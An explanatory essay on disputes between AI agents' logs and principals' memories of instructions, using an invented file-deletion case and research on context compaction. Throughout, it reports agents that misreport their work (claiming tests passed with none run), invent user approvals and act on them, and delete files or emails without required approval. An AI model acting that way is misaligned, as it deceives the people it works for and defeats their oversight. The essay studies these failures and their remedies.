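# When an AI agent's log and a person's memory of the instructions disagree

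## The problem: a literal log against a remembered agreement

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file manager or an email account, with little human involvement. Its principal is the person it works for and takes instructions from. When a task runs for days, the two can disagree about what the instructions were, because the software around the agent keeps the exact words of every message, while the principal mostly remembers the gist. This usually doesn't matter unless the agent does something that the words seem to allow but the principal remembers ruling out.

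In an invented case, simpler than most real ones, a principal tells an agent on day 1 to delete duplicate files older than two years from a shared drive, and adds, "Show me the list before you delete anything." On day 6, after seeing a list of 300 files, the principal writes, "Fine, carry on." On day 15, the agent deletes 2,100 more files without showing a second list. The principal objects, remembering an agreement that no file would be deleted unseen. In reply, the agent cites the "carry on" message.

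Each side assumes something the messages don't say. The principal never wrote that everything would be seen, or that one list was enough. It is certain that 2,400 files are gone and that the principal looked at one in eight of them.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common the failures that can lead to these disagreements are. In 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents, the researchers found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or pushed back. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38.33% of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 26.95%, and misreported its own work in 22.58% (an episode could fall into more than one category). Some agents had ignored a request to mark tasks as done only after explicit approval, which is close to the file case. But the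 researchers kept only complaints that the text of the session supported. They would probably have excluded a developer's complaint about a promise that wasn't in the log, so the figures are of little use for estimating how often memory and log disagree.

### What the two sides are holding

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. An application sends a language model the history of the task so far, and the model requests an action. The application executes the action, adds the result to the history and calls the model again.

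The words "principal" and "agent" come from law and economics, where both are usually people or firms. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses the law of agency to think about AI agents but leaves aside whether it legally applies to software. The prevailing view is that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense. Agency law is still useful here because lawyers have long experience with people who act on someone else's instructions, and Kolt points out that those instructions are often, if not always, ambiguous.

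The log is the series of messages and tool calls that the surrounding software records as they happen. (A tool call is the agent's request to do something outside the conversation, such as deleting a file.) A self-report is the agent's later account of what it was told or what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) relies on this difference, since the agent writes the final summary that the user reads but does not write the log. The study's log contains only tool calls, while a dispute over instructions needs the messages as well. In the file case, "Fine, carry on" is part of the log. The claim that "carry on" meant no further lists were needed is self-report, even though it quotes the log correctly.

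The agent may not be working from the log, either. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude Fable 5 has a window of 1,000,000 tokens. When the history of a task outgrows the window, or gets long enough to make the model reason worse, the software replaces it with a shorter summary, a step called compaction, and the agent continues from there. The full history usually stays in storage, but going back to it at every turn would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing an 800,000-token history to 100,000 tokens from scratch would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes for a single query. So by day 15, the principal's sentence from day 1 can still be in the log but missing from the text the agent is using.

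"Show me the list before you delete anything" is a standing condition, an instruction about how the work must be done that stays in force until withdrawn. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this a side constraint in *Lost in Context Compaction*. By their definition, removing a side constraint leaves the goal of the task the same but makes different behavior acceptable. The instruction about the list fits this definition because the agent could clear the drive of duplicates with or without showing a list. They say such a condition ends when the user revises or revokes it, or when its scope runs out. The dispute over the files is largely about whether "Fine, carry on" ended the condition in any of these ways.

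One of their examples is very similar to the file case. A user asks for an email telling Sarah that the user will be late, and wants to see the draft before the agent sends anything "from now on". The phrase "from now on" extends the condition to later emails. The principal in the file case wrote nothing so explicit, so a reading that extends the condition to later actions has to rely on the word "anything".

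Summaries also tend to lose conditions like this. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that compaction drops instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as instructions about what to build. Wang and colleagues set an agent to tidy an inbox, and it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and in none before it.

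Fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of memory, distinguishes verbatim memory, which is for exact words or other surface details, from gist memory, which is for the meaning a person took from them. In this theory, people store the two separately and rely more on gist as time passes. The principal's memory that "nothing would go unseen" is gist, so it may accurately convey what was meant without quoting what was said.

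### Four meanings of "what we agreed"

The most obvious candidate is the recorded words, which here are three short instructions: the order to delete, the condition about the list, and the go-ahead. Once someone has checked that the log is complete, nobody can reasonably dispute that the principal wrote them. But they leave gaps. "The list" is singular, though the job turned out to need more than one. "Carry on" has no object, so it could mean deleting those 300 files, finishing the whole job, or continuing in the same way with a list before each batch.

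The principal's original intent is what they wanted when giving the instruction, as distinct from the words they used. Writers on AI alignment have long distinguished the two. A table in *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between people and AI, contrasts "The agent does what I instruct it to do" with "The agent does what I intend it to do". *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) also separates instructions from intentions, and separates both from the preferences that a person's behavior reveals and from what the person would want if rational and informed. On day 1 the principal may have wanted a veto over every file, or may have wanted one look to see whether the agent could tell a true duplicate from a revised draft. The principal would have used the same sentence in either case. The instruction on day 6 also has an intent behind it, which may differ from the intent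 on day 1.

Both papers list things an agent might try to satisfy, but neither list includes the remembered gist, which is what a person later believes they asked for. This omission matters for a task that lasts two weeks. When the principal says on day 15 "what I meant was that I'd see everything", they are reporting a memory of their intent. The memory may be accurate, but by then nobody, including the principal, has direct access to the original intent. Everyone has to infer it from the words, the circumstances and the memory.

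The principal's present wishes come last, meaning what the principal wants when the agent must decide how to act. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015) explains that under agency law a principal can give a human agent new instructions at any point, and that the agent must interpret its existing instructions as it reasonably understands the principal would wish when it decides what to do. Wishes can also change without anyone forgetting the original instructions. For example, a colleague mentions that the old versions are needed after all, and the principal no longer wants the files deleted, regardless of the list.

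The same log can fit several histories. Every row below has the same messages as the example, word for word, and a principal who sincerely remembers that nothing would go unseen.

| Wanted on day 1 | Meant by "carry on" on day 6 | Wants now | What has come apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| To approve every file | Delete these 300, then send the next list | To approve every file | The words are looser than the intent; intent, memory and wishes agree |
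| To test the agent's judgment once | Do the rest without me | To approve every file | The memory no longer matches the original intent |
| To approve every file | Delete these 300, then send the next list | To have the job finished, with no more lists | The present wishes have left both intent and memory behind |
| To approve every file | Delete these 300, then send the next list | To keep every remaining file | The present wishes contradict even the order to delete |

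The principal in the top row remembers the past correctly, while the one in the row below sincerely misremembers it. Both would write the same angry message on day 15, and the three instructions in the log would not show which of them was right. Memory can also err in the other direction. Someone who did want to approve every file might later remember the first list as a trial run, and so never complain. A study that starts from complaints, like that of Tang and colleagues, cannot detect such a case.

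### Judging the deletion and choosing what comes next

The principal's objection mixes two questions. Did the agent have authority to delete the 2,100 files? And what should it do now?

Whether the agent had authority depends on the facts as of day 15. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, a human agent has actual authority if they reasonably believe, "at the time of taking action", that the principal wants them to take that action, and if that belief accords with what the principal has conveyed to them. A message the principal writes afterwards may help to show what the earlier ones meant, but it cannot have guided the agent on day 15.

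What the agent should do now depends heavily on the person's objection. Under the same *Restatement*, a principal can revoke authority, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. Whatever "carry on" meant on day 6, an agent that has just read an angry message about unseen deletions may no longer have any authority it had that morning.

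Whether the agent had authority to delete the files and whether it may continue are therefore separate questions. The agent may have had authority and still have to stop. Or it may have lacked authority but now be free to continue, because the principal has checked the names of the deleted files, found nothing missing and told it to finish. People in a dispute tend to answer one question with evidence about the other. "You wrote 'carry on'" is a poor reply to someone asking for the next batch to wait. "I want to see everything" establishes what the principal wants today, but it takes more evidence to show that the agent should have known this on day 15.

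That work falls into eight steps, which follow the order of the reasoning. Events don't always happen in that order, because an agent with another batch ready has to act or wait while people are still on the first step.

1. Check what the agent's record consists of, and whether the principal is reading the log or the agent's own account of it.
2. Check which instructions survived the agent's summaries, and in particular whether the condition from day 1 was still in the text the agent used on day 15.
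3. Judge what a remembered gist can establish, given that it preserves a meaning and seldom a wording.
4. Take the principal's account of day 1 and day 6, and weigh it against the log.
5. Find when the instruction changed. It may have changed when the principal wrote "carry on", or later, in a summary or in the principal's memory.
6. Decide what the recorded words meant, above all "the list" and "carry on".
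7. Decide whether the agent had authority on day 15, and whose wishes govern now, on a drive that other people also use.
8. Act or ask while the question is open, then record the answer where both the principal and the agent will find it.

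## Check what the agent's record consists of

When the principal complains on day 15, the agent replies by quoting "Fine, carry on". The quotation is accurate, but the reply doesn't prove it, because the agent wrote the reply after the complaint and an invented quotation would look the same. To find out what the principal wrote on day 6, someone has to open the messages that the software stored.

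### Plan, log and self-report

"The agent's record" can mean the log, a self-report, or a plan that the agent stated before acting, such as "I'll list the duplicates, wait for approval, then delete them." Only the log comes from outside the agent. (It does contain the agent's messages, but only as proof that the agent wrote them, which doesn't make them true.)

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how far an agent's report of its work can differ from the log. They used 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' real work with coding agents, which contains 355,942 tool calls. They treated the agent's final message in each session as its self-report. Their main measure, omission, is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. It averaged 0.906, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven on average. They also measured recoverability by giving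 a language model only the report and asking it to reconstruct the types of action the agent had taken, such as reading files or running commands. The reconstructions averaged 0.202 on a scale from 0 to 1, where both missing and invented actions lower the score.

The omission figure looks worse than it is because the method matches each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions, however honest the agent is. If the agent in the file case made 2,100 separate deletion calls and then truthfully wrote "I deleted 2,100 duplicates", the method would count 2,099 of them as omitted. Omission therefore doesn't imply falsehood, but it does mean that the principal can't learn much from what a report leaves out. A report that never mentions a second list is weak evidence that the agent didn't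 send one, because reports leave out nearly everything. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher when the developer later had to change the agent's code.

The information the agents chose to include was sometimes wrong. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log contained no test run. In another, it reported pushing its changes to the remote copy of the project, but the log contained no such command.

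The researchers also suspected that agents report what they had planned to do instead of what they did. Their repair index tests this by comparing the report R with the plan P and the log L:

repair index = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

Here C(R, P) is the share of the report's steps that also occur in the plan in the same order, and C(R, L) is the same share for the log. Suppose the agent planned to search the drive, save a list for the principal and delete the duplicates, but skipped the list and reported all three steps. All three are in the plan, so C(R, P) is 1. Only two are in the log, so C(R, L) is 2/3. The index is 1/3. A positive index means the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

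Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was zero, so agents didn't generally report their plans as deeds. But the index rose as agents departed from their plans, and was about 0.77 higher when a plan was abandoned completely than when it was followed completely. Part of this rise comes from how the index is calculated. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so the index can't be above zero. A log with few types of action also tends to raise both the index and the measured departure from the plan. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the length of the three records, which hardly changed the result, but this wouldn't remove either effect. The finding is a good reason to check a reported step that was also planned, but probably not a good estimate of how often such steps are missing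 from the log.

They also tried to count how many of the agents' claims the log supported, but the method failed. A language model judged the claims that simple matching rules couldn't classify, and its verdicts matched the researchers' own on only 56% of the 99 claims they checked. The model had accepted 67% of those claims, while the researchers accepted 36%. They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall finding that 35.3% of claims lacked support. The 36% doesn't describe agents' reports in general either, because the researchers chose the 99 claims to cover every type of verdict. This result matters to anyone who plans to settle a dispute by having a second AI read the log, because this model accepted far too many of the agents' claims.

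All of these sessions involved coding agents, and 82.9% came from one product, Claude Code. An agent that tidies a shared drive may write quite different reports. The study's log also contains only tool calls, so it can't show how often an agent misreports what its principal said, which is the issue in the file case.

### When the agent takes its own words for the user's

An agent can also be wrong about who said something. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes a session in which Dwyer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for the five worst errors in a draft article. The agent listed five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It took this for Dwyer's answer and published the draft with the errors in it. When Dwyer asked what had happened, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In another session,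 the agent failed to finish a search for cheap flights, asked whether it should try again, and answered its own question with "That's enough, thanks!"

Agents also make the opposite mistake. *XYEval* (2026) planted misleading advice in users' requests, and the agents often presented the advice as their own idea. Phrases like "I think" became more than twice as common.

An agent can mistake its own words for the user's because a language model receives the whole conversation as one long text, with markers showing where each speaker begins. Normally, when the model produces the marker that opens the user's turn, the software stops it and waits for a person to type. But the model may write something that reads like a user's message without producing the marker, then carry on as if the user had sent it. The software may also put text that no user typed under the user's label.

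Whether the model or the software made the mistake matters a lot to someone relying on the log. If the model did, the invented sentence is in the log under the agent's label, and anyone who looks will find it. If the software did, the log itself is wrong.

Dwyer's follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), argues that the software was labelling the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user, which would explain why the agent was so sure of itself. An update to the post is less certain. Readers had seen similar behavior in other products and with other companies' models, including on the ChatGPT website, and it seemed to happen more when a conversation was close to filling the context window. These reports point toward the models, although different products could have similar bugs.

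Other evidence suggests that models don't distinguish between speakers very strictly. In a LessWrong post, *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, two users describe leaving the agent alone to monitor training runs. It sent itself messages labeled as coming from a human, and sometimes changed how it was monitoring because of them. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tests the issue experimentally on open-weight models. The researchers put an instruction from the operator (the business running the application) either in the system message, where it belongs, or in a user message with a written label, then added a conflicting instruction. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the operator's instruction prevailed less often from the system message than from the labeled user message, by 6.41 to 48.75% on the Qwen 3 models. The design can't separate the effect of the instruction's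 position from the effect of the tool descriptions next to it. Still, a model that gives a written label this much weight could plausibly mistake a sentence that merely sounds like the user for one the user sent.

In at least one product, both explanations were right. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, found the words "I choose B" (in Chinese) in a conversation. The user hadn't typed them, but the agent had acted on them. In the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. Cursor's software sometimes sent the model a message to continue an interrupted reply when the reply was already complete. The model also sometimes reproduced the labels that mark a user's message, which made its own text look like the user's. The staff later wrote that the false interruptions should be much less common in newer versions,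 but that they had no date for fixing the fake messages.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have explained Dwyer's case publicly. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes, none of which involved mixing up speakers. But the company has since changed what can count as the user's approval. Claude Code had been treating messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as if someone had typed them. In June, Anthropic stopped such messages from approving a pending action in auto mode, a setting in which the agent asks the user about fewer of its actions. In July, it added a statement to notices from background tasks that no human input has occurred. The stated purpose was to stop the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals", which suggests that the company had seen some. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two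 Months* (2026), a commentary on these updates, adds that permission relayed from another session no longer counts as the user's own. These changes limit the damage an invented approval can do, but they don't establish where Dwyer's came from.

### Asking the agent what was said

The principal could skip the log and ask the agent, "Didn't we agree that I'd see everything?" The answer is useful only if the agent would answer differently when the claim is false. No published study seems to have tested this by having a user make a false claim about instructions given earlier in a task and counting how often the agent accepts it.

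Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest test in *OP-Bench*, writing 200 questions that took for granted something the user had never told the assistant. The scale ran from 0, for going along with the invention completely, to 100, for resisting it completely. Four models scored between 26.4 and 68.45 without any stored memories of the user, and did worse with a memory system, scoring between 14.0 and 26.8. It's a bit alarming that access to real memories made the models more willing to confirm false ones. But the questions were about users' lives, the models were older ones such as GPT-4o-mini, and the memory systems supplied selected or condensed pieces of past conversations. An agent should do better if it can search for the exact words of day 1 and does so.

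Much more research exists on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, but it mostly tests other kinds of claims. For example, *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested stereotypes and false beliefs about the world. A model may well give in to a user about how stoplights work but not about a message it can look up, or the reverse, so it's better to treat how often models give in about instructions as unknown than to borrow a rate from this research.

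An apology is also hard to interpret. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied replies to users who disagreed with a model. It found that 58.7% of replies with an explicit apology still maintained the original claim, not much lower than the 68.1% of replies without one. Chatbots also apologize for things they have no record of. In an example from *Chatbot apologies* (2025), a user opened a new conversation by complaining about a wrong answer from "the other day". The chatbot promised to make things right and asked what the topic had been.

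In the anecdotes about speaker errors, agents responded differently to being corrected. Dwyer's agent rejected a correction that was true. When one of the LessWrong commenters told the agent that they hadn't typed a message, it agreed and disregarded the message. So in the file case, "You're right, I'm sorry" wouldn't establish that the principal had asked to see every list, nor would "You told me to carry on" establish that the principal had typed those words.

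### Five checks on the log

The principal should begin with the raw messages and tool calls stored by the software, which the screen may not show. In the same July update, Anthropic changed Claude Code's overview of running agents to show a headline written by a classifier instead of the tool call's text. If a self-report is wrong, there will usually be no matching entry in the raw messages. A search won't find the quoted sentence, or the numbers won't add up. In the file case, there should be one list of 300 files, one message with the words "carry on", and 2,100 deletions on day 15. If the agent says it showed a second list, some message has to contain that list.

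The principal also needs to find out how each message arrived, because its speaker label may not show who wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, the results of tool calls reach Claude models in messages labelled "user", though no person wrote them. Since May 2026, when Anthropic (2026) introduced system messages in the middle of a conversation, an application can also use a message labelled "system" to relay something that the user typed while the agent was working. An invented approval may be inside one of the agent's own messages, or it may follow the agent's question with no trace of anyone typing in the chat window. "Fine, carry on" needs this check more than most messages do, because agents have invented short, friendly approvals in several of the reported cases. If the agent turned out to have written it, nobody would need to argue about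 what it meant.

Timestamps help when a label is in doubt, as long as the software attached them. The fake message in the Cursor case included a full date, time and time zone, but these were part of the invented text. An approval is suspicious if it arrives a second after a long list, while the principal was on a plane, or before the question it answers. The order of events matters even when every message is genuine. If the principal wrote "Fine, carry on" before the list of 300 appeared on the screen, they may have been replying to something else, perhaps a progress update.

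The record may also be incomplete. One of the bugs Anthropic fixed in July had silently lost messages that users sent while Claude was working, if the agent then reached its turn limit. It's unclear whether a lost message still made it into the saved transcript. Suppose the principal had added "and send me the next list too" a minute after "Fine, carry on". With a bug like this, the principal would remember a real instruction that the agent never received. A missing message may show up as a break in the numbering, a tool call with no result, or a reply to something that isn't there. It may also leave no sign, so it's worth looking for copies on the principal's side, such as a screenshot or a phone notification.

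Even a complete log can contain more than the agent had in view when it acted, because of compaction or bugs. Anthropic found that, from March 26 to April 10, a bug in Claude Code kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. An agent affected by this bug on day 15 couldn't look up why it had taken "carry on" to cover the whole job. If asked, it could still offer a reason, but it would be inferring that reason from the messages.

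Finally, the principal should ask who could have edited the file. If the log is on a computer where the agent can change files, the agent may be able to change the log. Anthropic's July update added a rule to auto mode that blocks tampering with transcripts, so the company thought tampering worth preventing, though the rule doesn't prove that any agent had done it. The principal and whoever administers the computer may also be able to edit the file. Signs of editing include a file that was changed after the last event in it, or a copy on the provider's servers that differs from the local one. A skilled edit would leave the log consistent, so it is best to compare the log with something outside it. In the file case, the shared drive probably has its own history of deletions. If that history has 2,400 entries and the log has fewer, either the software failed to record some of them or someone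 removed them.

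## Check which instructions survived the agent's summaries

Even if the log passes every check and the principal did write "Show me the list before you delete anything" on day 1, the agent may have deleted the 2,100 files without that instruction in its context. An agent's context can be compacted into a summary several times during a two-week task, and any of those summaries could have left the instruction out. Losing the instruction this way is a different failure from reading it and deciding that it no longer applies, but the same 2,100 deletions would appear in the log either way.

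### How a summary replaces the history

The software counts the tokens in the history as the task goes on. According to Salle and colleagues, most agent software starts compaction when the history fills around 90 to 95% of the context window. The software sends the history to a language model, usually the one already doing the task, with a prompt to summarize it. Anthropic's default prompt, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, asks for "the state, next steps, learnings etc." The software then starts a fresh context with the summary in it. A developer can also carry the last few turns over word for word, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*.

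The summary is very short. In tests by Wang and colleagues, histories of 100,000 tokens became summaries averaging about 350 to 860 tokens, and summaries of much shorter histories were nearly as long. When the context fills up again, the summarizer works from the previous summary and whatever has happened since, not the original messages. A condition that one summary leaves out therefore stays out unless someone restates it or the agent looks it up.

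To look up the original instruction, the agent needs a saved copy of the history. Salle and colleagues wrote the full history to a file and gave the file's location in the summary. This didn't improve scores on any of their three benchmarks, and one model did worse on one of them. The scores measured success at the task, so they don't show whether any agent used the file to recover a lost condition. But an agent has little reason to look for an instruction it doesn't know is missing.

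Somewhat like a person relying on gist memory, an agent working from a summary has some of the meaning and few of the words. But people come to rely on gist gradually, while an agent has every word until compaction, then loses most of them at once. A person's gist is also the meaning they took from something, while a summarizer selects what seems useful for continuing the task. The summarizer prompt in OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, includes an instruction to preserve exact file paths and error messages. In the file case, the agent could therefore have the path of every folder but no record that anyone wanted to see a list. The principal probably remembers wanting the list but not the exact paths.

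### How often a condition gets lost

The inbox experiment resembles the file case. Wang and colleagues based it on an incident reported by Summer Yue, whose agent started deleting emails despite an instruction to confirm first. They gave an agent 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. After compaction at 100,000 tokens, a scripted user wrote messages such as "Keep going" but never approved a deletion.

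In 28 of the 30 sessions where the agent deleted emails after compaction, the condition was missing from the summary. The agent deleted emails in 37% of the 75 sessions where the condition was lost, but in only 8% of the 25 where it survived. The 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases, so these percentages are less precise than a sample of 100 suggests.

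Restating the condition in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote something resembling an approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. Compaction can't fully explain failures like these, because the instruction was in the context.

The same researchers built a larger test suite, CONPACT, which sorts conditions into five types.

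| Type | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the agent may do | "show me what you're about to do and wait for my go-ahead" |
| Information | What the agent may reveal or pass on | "Don't write my phone number into any file, note, or form." |
| Process | How the agent reaches an answer | "Always do a web search before answering" |
| Preference | Which of several acceptable options it picks | "When you give measurements, use metric, not imperial." |
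| Output | The form of its replies | "Reply in bullet points only, no paragraphs." |

The condition in the file case is an action condition under this scheme. In the main tests, the researchers added one of 15 conditions to the first user message of a long history, had a summarizer compact the history, and checked the result in two ways. One measure, retention, is the share of summaries that still contain the condition, in any wording. GPT-5.4 labeled the summaries for retention, and its labels matched a human annotator's on all 50 summaries compared.

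Effective retention measures behavior. A model receives the summary and a question with two possible answers, only one of which complies with the condition. The formula is

effective retention = (C − N) / (U − N)

where C is the share of compliant answers after compaction, N is the share when the model has the full history but the condition was never in it, and U is the share when the condition comes directly after the summary. When gpt-oss-120b summarized histories of tool use with Anthropic's prompt, C was 58.5%, N was 46.1% and U was 98.3%. Effective retention was therefore 12.4 / 52.2, or 23.8%. Retention in the same test was 18.5%.

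U is a demanding standard, because the condition is almost the last thing the model reads before it answers. With the full history and the condition in its original place at the beginning, compliance was only 65.1%. So compaction lowered compliance by 6.6 percentage points in this test, and the model would have fallen well short of 98.3% even without it. A second test, using six of the conditions, was closer to what agents do, because the model wrote its own replies and tool calls instead of choosing an answer. There, compaction removed nearly all of the condition's effect. Compliance fell from 73.4% with the full history to 31.8% after compaction, compared with 27.8% for a model that had never received the condition.

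Retention averaged 17% across all summarizers and settings, but it depended heavily on where the condition appeared. In histories of tool use, gpt-oss-120b with OpenClaw's prompt kept 36% of conditions from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. In the file case, the condition dates from day 1 and "Fine, carry on" from day 6, so a summary written soon after day 6 could easily keep the go-ahead and lose the condition, whether or not the go-ahead had ended it.

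Shorter histories helped a lot. In the tool-use setting, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens. Repeating a condition also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions, but made little difference after about thirty. Emphasis helped less. With Anthropic's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 9.1% of plainly worded conditions in histories of tool use, 18.5% of those starting "For the rest of this session", 22.0% of those starting "This is an important constraint", and 24.1% of those using both phrases. The principal in the file case used neither phrase, while the conditions behind the 17% average all said they applied for the rest of the session.

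### Why another study found 81%

Salle and colleagues found much less loss in real work. They used a language model to identify constraints that users had stated in 44 coding sessions from SWE-chat and that still applied when compaction happened. It listed 269. A language model also compared each constraint with the next summary and rated 81% as preserved. A model from a different company rated 75.5% as preserved.

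The 81% is an average over very different kinds of instruction. Over a third of the constraints were feature requirements, which describe what to build, and the summaries dropped only 6.2% of these. They dropped 35.9% of process instructions and 36.8% of scope exclusions, which set limits on what the agent may change. The process category here includes requests to pause for review between phases, so it would probably cover "Show me the list before you delete anything", which CONPACT classes as an action condition.

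CONPACT leaves out feature requirements because they belong to the task, and this omission accounts for part of the gap between 17% and 81%. The real summaries preserved about 64% of the instructions that most resemble CONPACT's side constraints.

The choice of summarizer probably matters more. The 17% is a plain average over eight methods. Two of them shorten the history without writing a summary, and they kept almost nothing. Four used open-weight models to write summaries and averaged 9%. The other two used GPT-5.4-mini with different prompts and averaged 50%, although results ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the prompt and the type of history. The SWE-chat summaries came from Claude Code, which uses different models from these.

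The conditions also differed. Many conditions in CONPACT, such as an instruction to write every number as a word, had nothing to do with the surrounding history. In a real session, a condition usually concerns the work at hand, and the user or the agent may mention it again. But this can't explain the whole difference, because Wang and colleagues also tested 126 conditions that people had written in real software issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. That test didn't include GPT-5.4-mini, which is another reason to suspect that the models account for some of the difference.

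Finally, the CONPACT judge looked for a stated instruction, while the SWE-chat judge also accepted a clear implication. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes. For the file case, the most relevant estimate is a loss of around a third at a single compaction, because it comes from process instructions in real sessions, but the sample included only 39 of them.

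A long task may also involve many compactions. Salle and colleagues counted the rules missing from successive summaries on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the prompt included a request for constraints that should persist. Part of this rise may come from the mix of models, because the GPT models tended to compact more often than Claude Opus 4.6 and omitted more rules. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

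### Whether agents break the conditions they lose

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents still follow a policy after their context is compacted, using nine short scenarios. In one, a policy forbids emailing anyone outside the company, some unrelated work follows, and the user then asks the agent to email an outside lawyer. Across seven models, agents never broke the policy while it was in the context. After one compaction, they broke it 30% of the time. When they were given no policy, they took the same actions 47% of the time. Three judges checked 81 of the compacted runs. Agents broke the policy in none of the 18 runs where it had survived and in 40% of the 63 where it hadn't.

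Two further tests point to the summary as the cause. The model GLM-5.1 broke the policy 60% of the time when working from a summary that omitted it, and 0% of the time after Chen put the policy back into the same summary. Chen also had some models continue from summaries written by others. Agents broke the policy 7 to 13% of the time with GLM-5.1's summaries, whichever model was acting, and 33 to 93% of the time with summaries by DeepSeek or Claude. GLM-5.1 had looked like the most obedient model mostly because it wrote better summaries.

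Compaction most affected arbitrary policies, such as a spending limit, that a model would have no reason to follow unless told. Violations of these rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for safety rules that models tend to follow anyway. A request to see a list before deleting duplicates is probably closer to the arbitrary kind. In a separate test with three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the policy was in the system message, which the software preserved. Violations rose by 50 points when the policy was an ordinary user instruction, like the one in the file case.

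The 30% figure depends on unusually harsh settings, because Chen deliberately kept the summaries short. When the word limit rose from 15 to 300, the share of summaries that preserved the policy rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%.

In real sessions, the link between dropping a constraint from the summary and breaking it is weaker. Salle and colleagues found that agents broke 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that came up again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%), a difference that could easily be chance. Another 24 dropped constraints never came up again. Agents may also follow a lost condition for other reasons. When the conditions came from real software issues, agents complied 80 to 86% of the time after compaction, although most of the summaries had lost the conditions.

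The file case is more like Chen's scenarios in that the agent is bound to reach a point where the instruction applies. Every scenario ends with a request that conflicts with the policy, and an agent told to delete duplicates will eventually reach the point where it should show a list. If the condition was missing on day 15, its absence plausibly caused the deletions. This isn't proven, because an agent that could see the condition might still have read "carry on" as permission for everything.

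### Conditions that survive with a different meaning

A summary can also keep a condition but change what it requires. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) traced 35 failed runs of an agent using simulated apps. In 29 of them, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in a summary, and in 15 the summarizer had changed the task's meaning when restating it. For example, a user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary turned this into a decision to omit meditation, so the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to "no".

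In these tests, the agent followed the summary even though the user's original instruction stayed in its context throughout. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain because language models did the tracing. But the inbox experiment produced a similar case, in which the user had asked for suggestions and the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

### Keeping conditions outside the summary

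The most direct remedy is to store standing conditions separately, so that the summarizer can't lose them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and add any standing condition to a list, which the software attached to every summary. Retention rose to between 90.3% and 95.1%, depending on the type of history, and compliance to between 93.4% and 96.3%. Telling the summarizer to preserve every condition was much less effective, bringing retention in ordinary chat histories to 37.6% at best, compared with 90.3% for the separate list.

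The extractor might still have missed the condition in the file case. It is prompted to record an instruction only if that instruction would clearly still apply after an unrelated question several turns later, and "Show me the list before you delete anything" could look like part of the current task. The published description also has no step for removing a condition, so if the principal did mean to end this one on day 6, the instruction to ask would stay on the list.

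Chen tested a similar method, in which the software reinserts the exact policy after each compaction. This reduced violations to zero in all seven models and used about 47 tokens. Someone has to identify the policy first, which is easier for a company rule than for a remark in the middle of a chat.

Min and Chen took the opposite approach and deleted summary entries that had no source in the tool results or the previous summary. This made agents more reliable on their benchmarks, where the user's instruction never left the context. In the file case, the method might delete an accurate note that the principal wanted to see a list, because the tested version doesn't count user messages as a source.

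### Find the summary in force on day 15

In the file case, the check starts at the first of the 2,100 deletions and goes back through the log to the last compaction before it. When the agent made that deletion, its context held the summary from that compaction, any messages the software had carried over, and everything added since, along with the system message and any separate list of conditions. The check should also cover any tool call in which the agent reopened the saved history, since this could have brought the sentence from day 1 back into the context.

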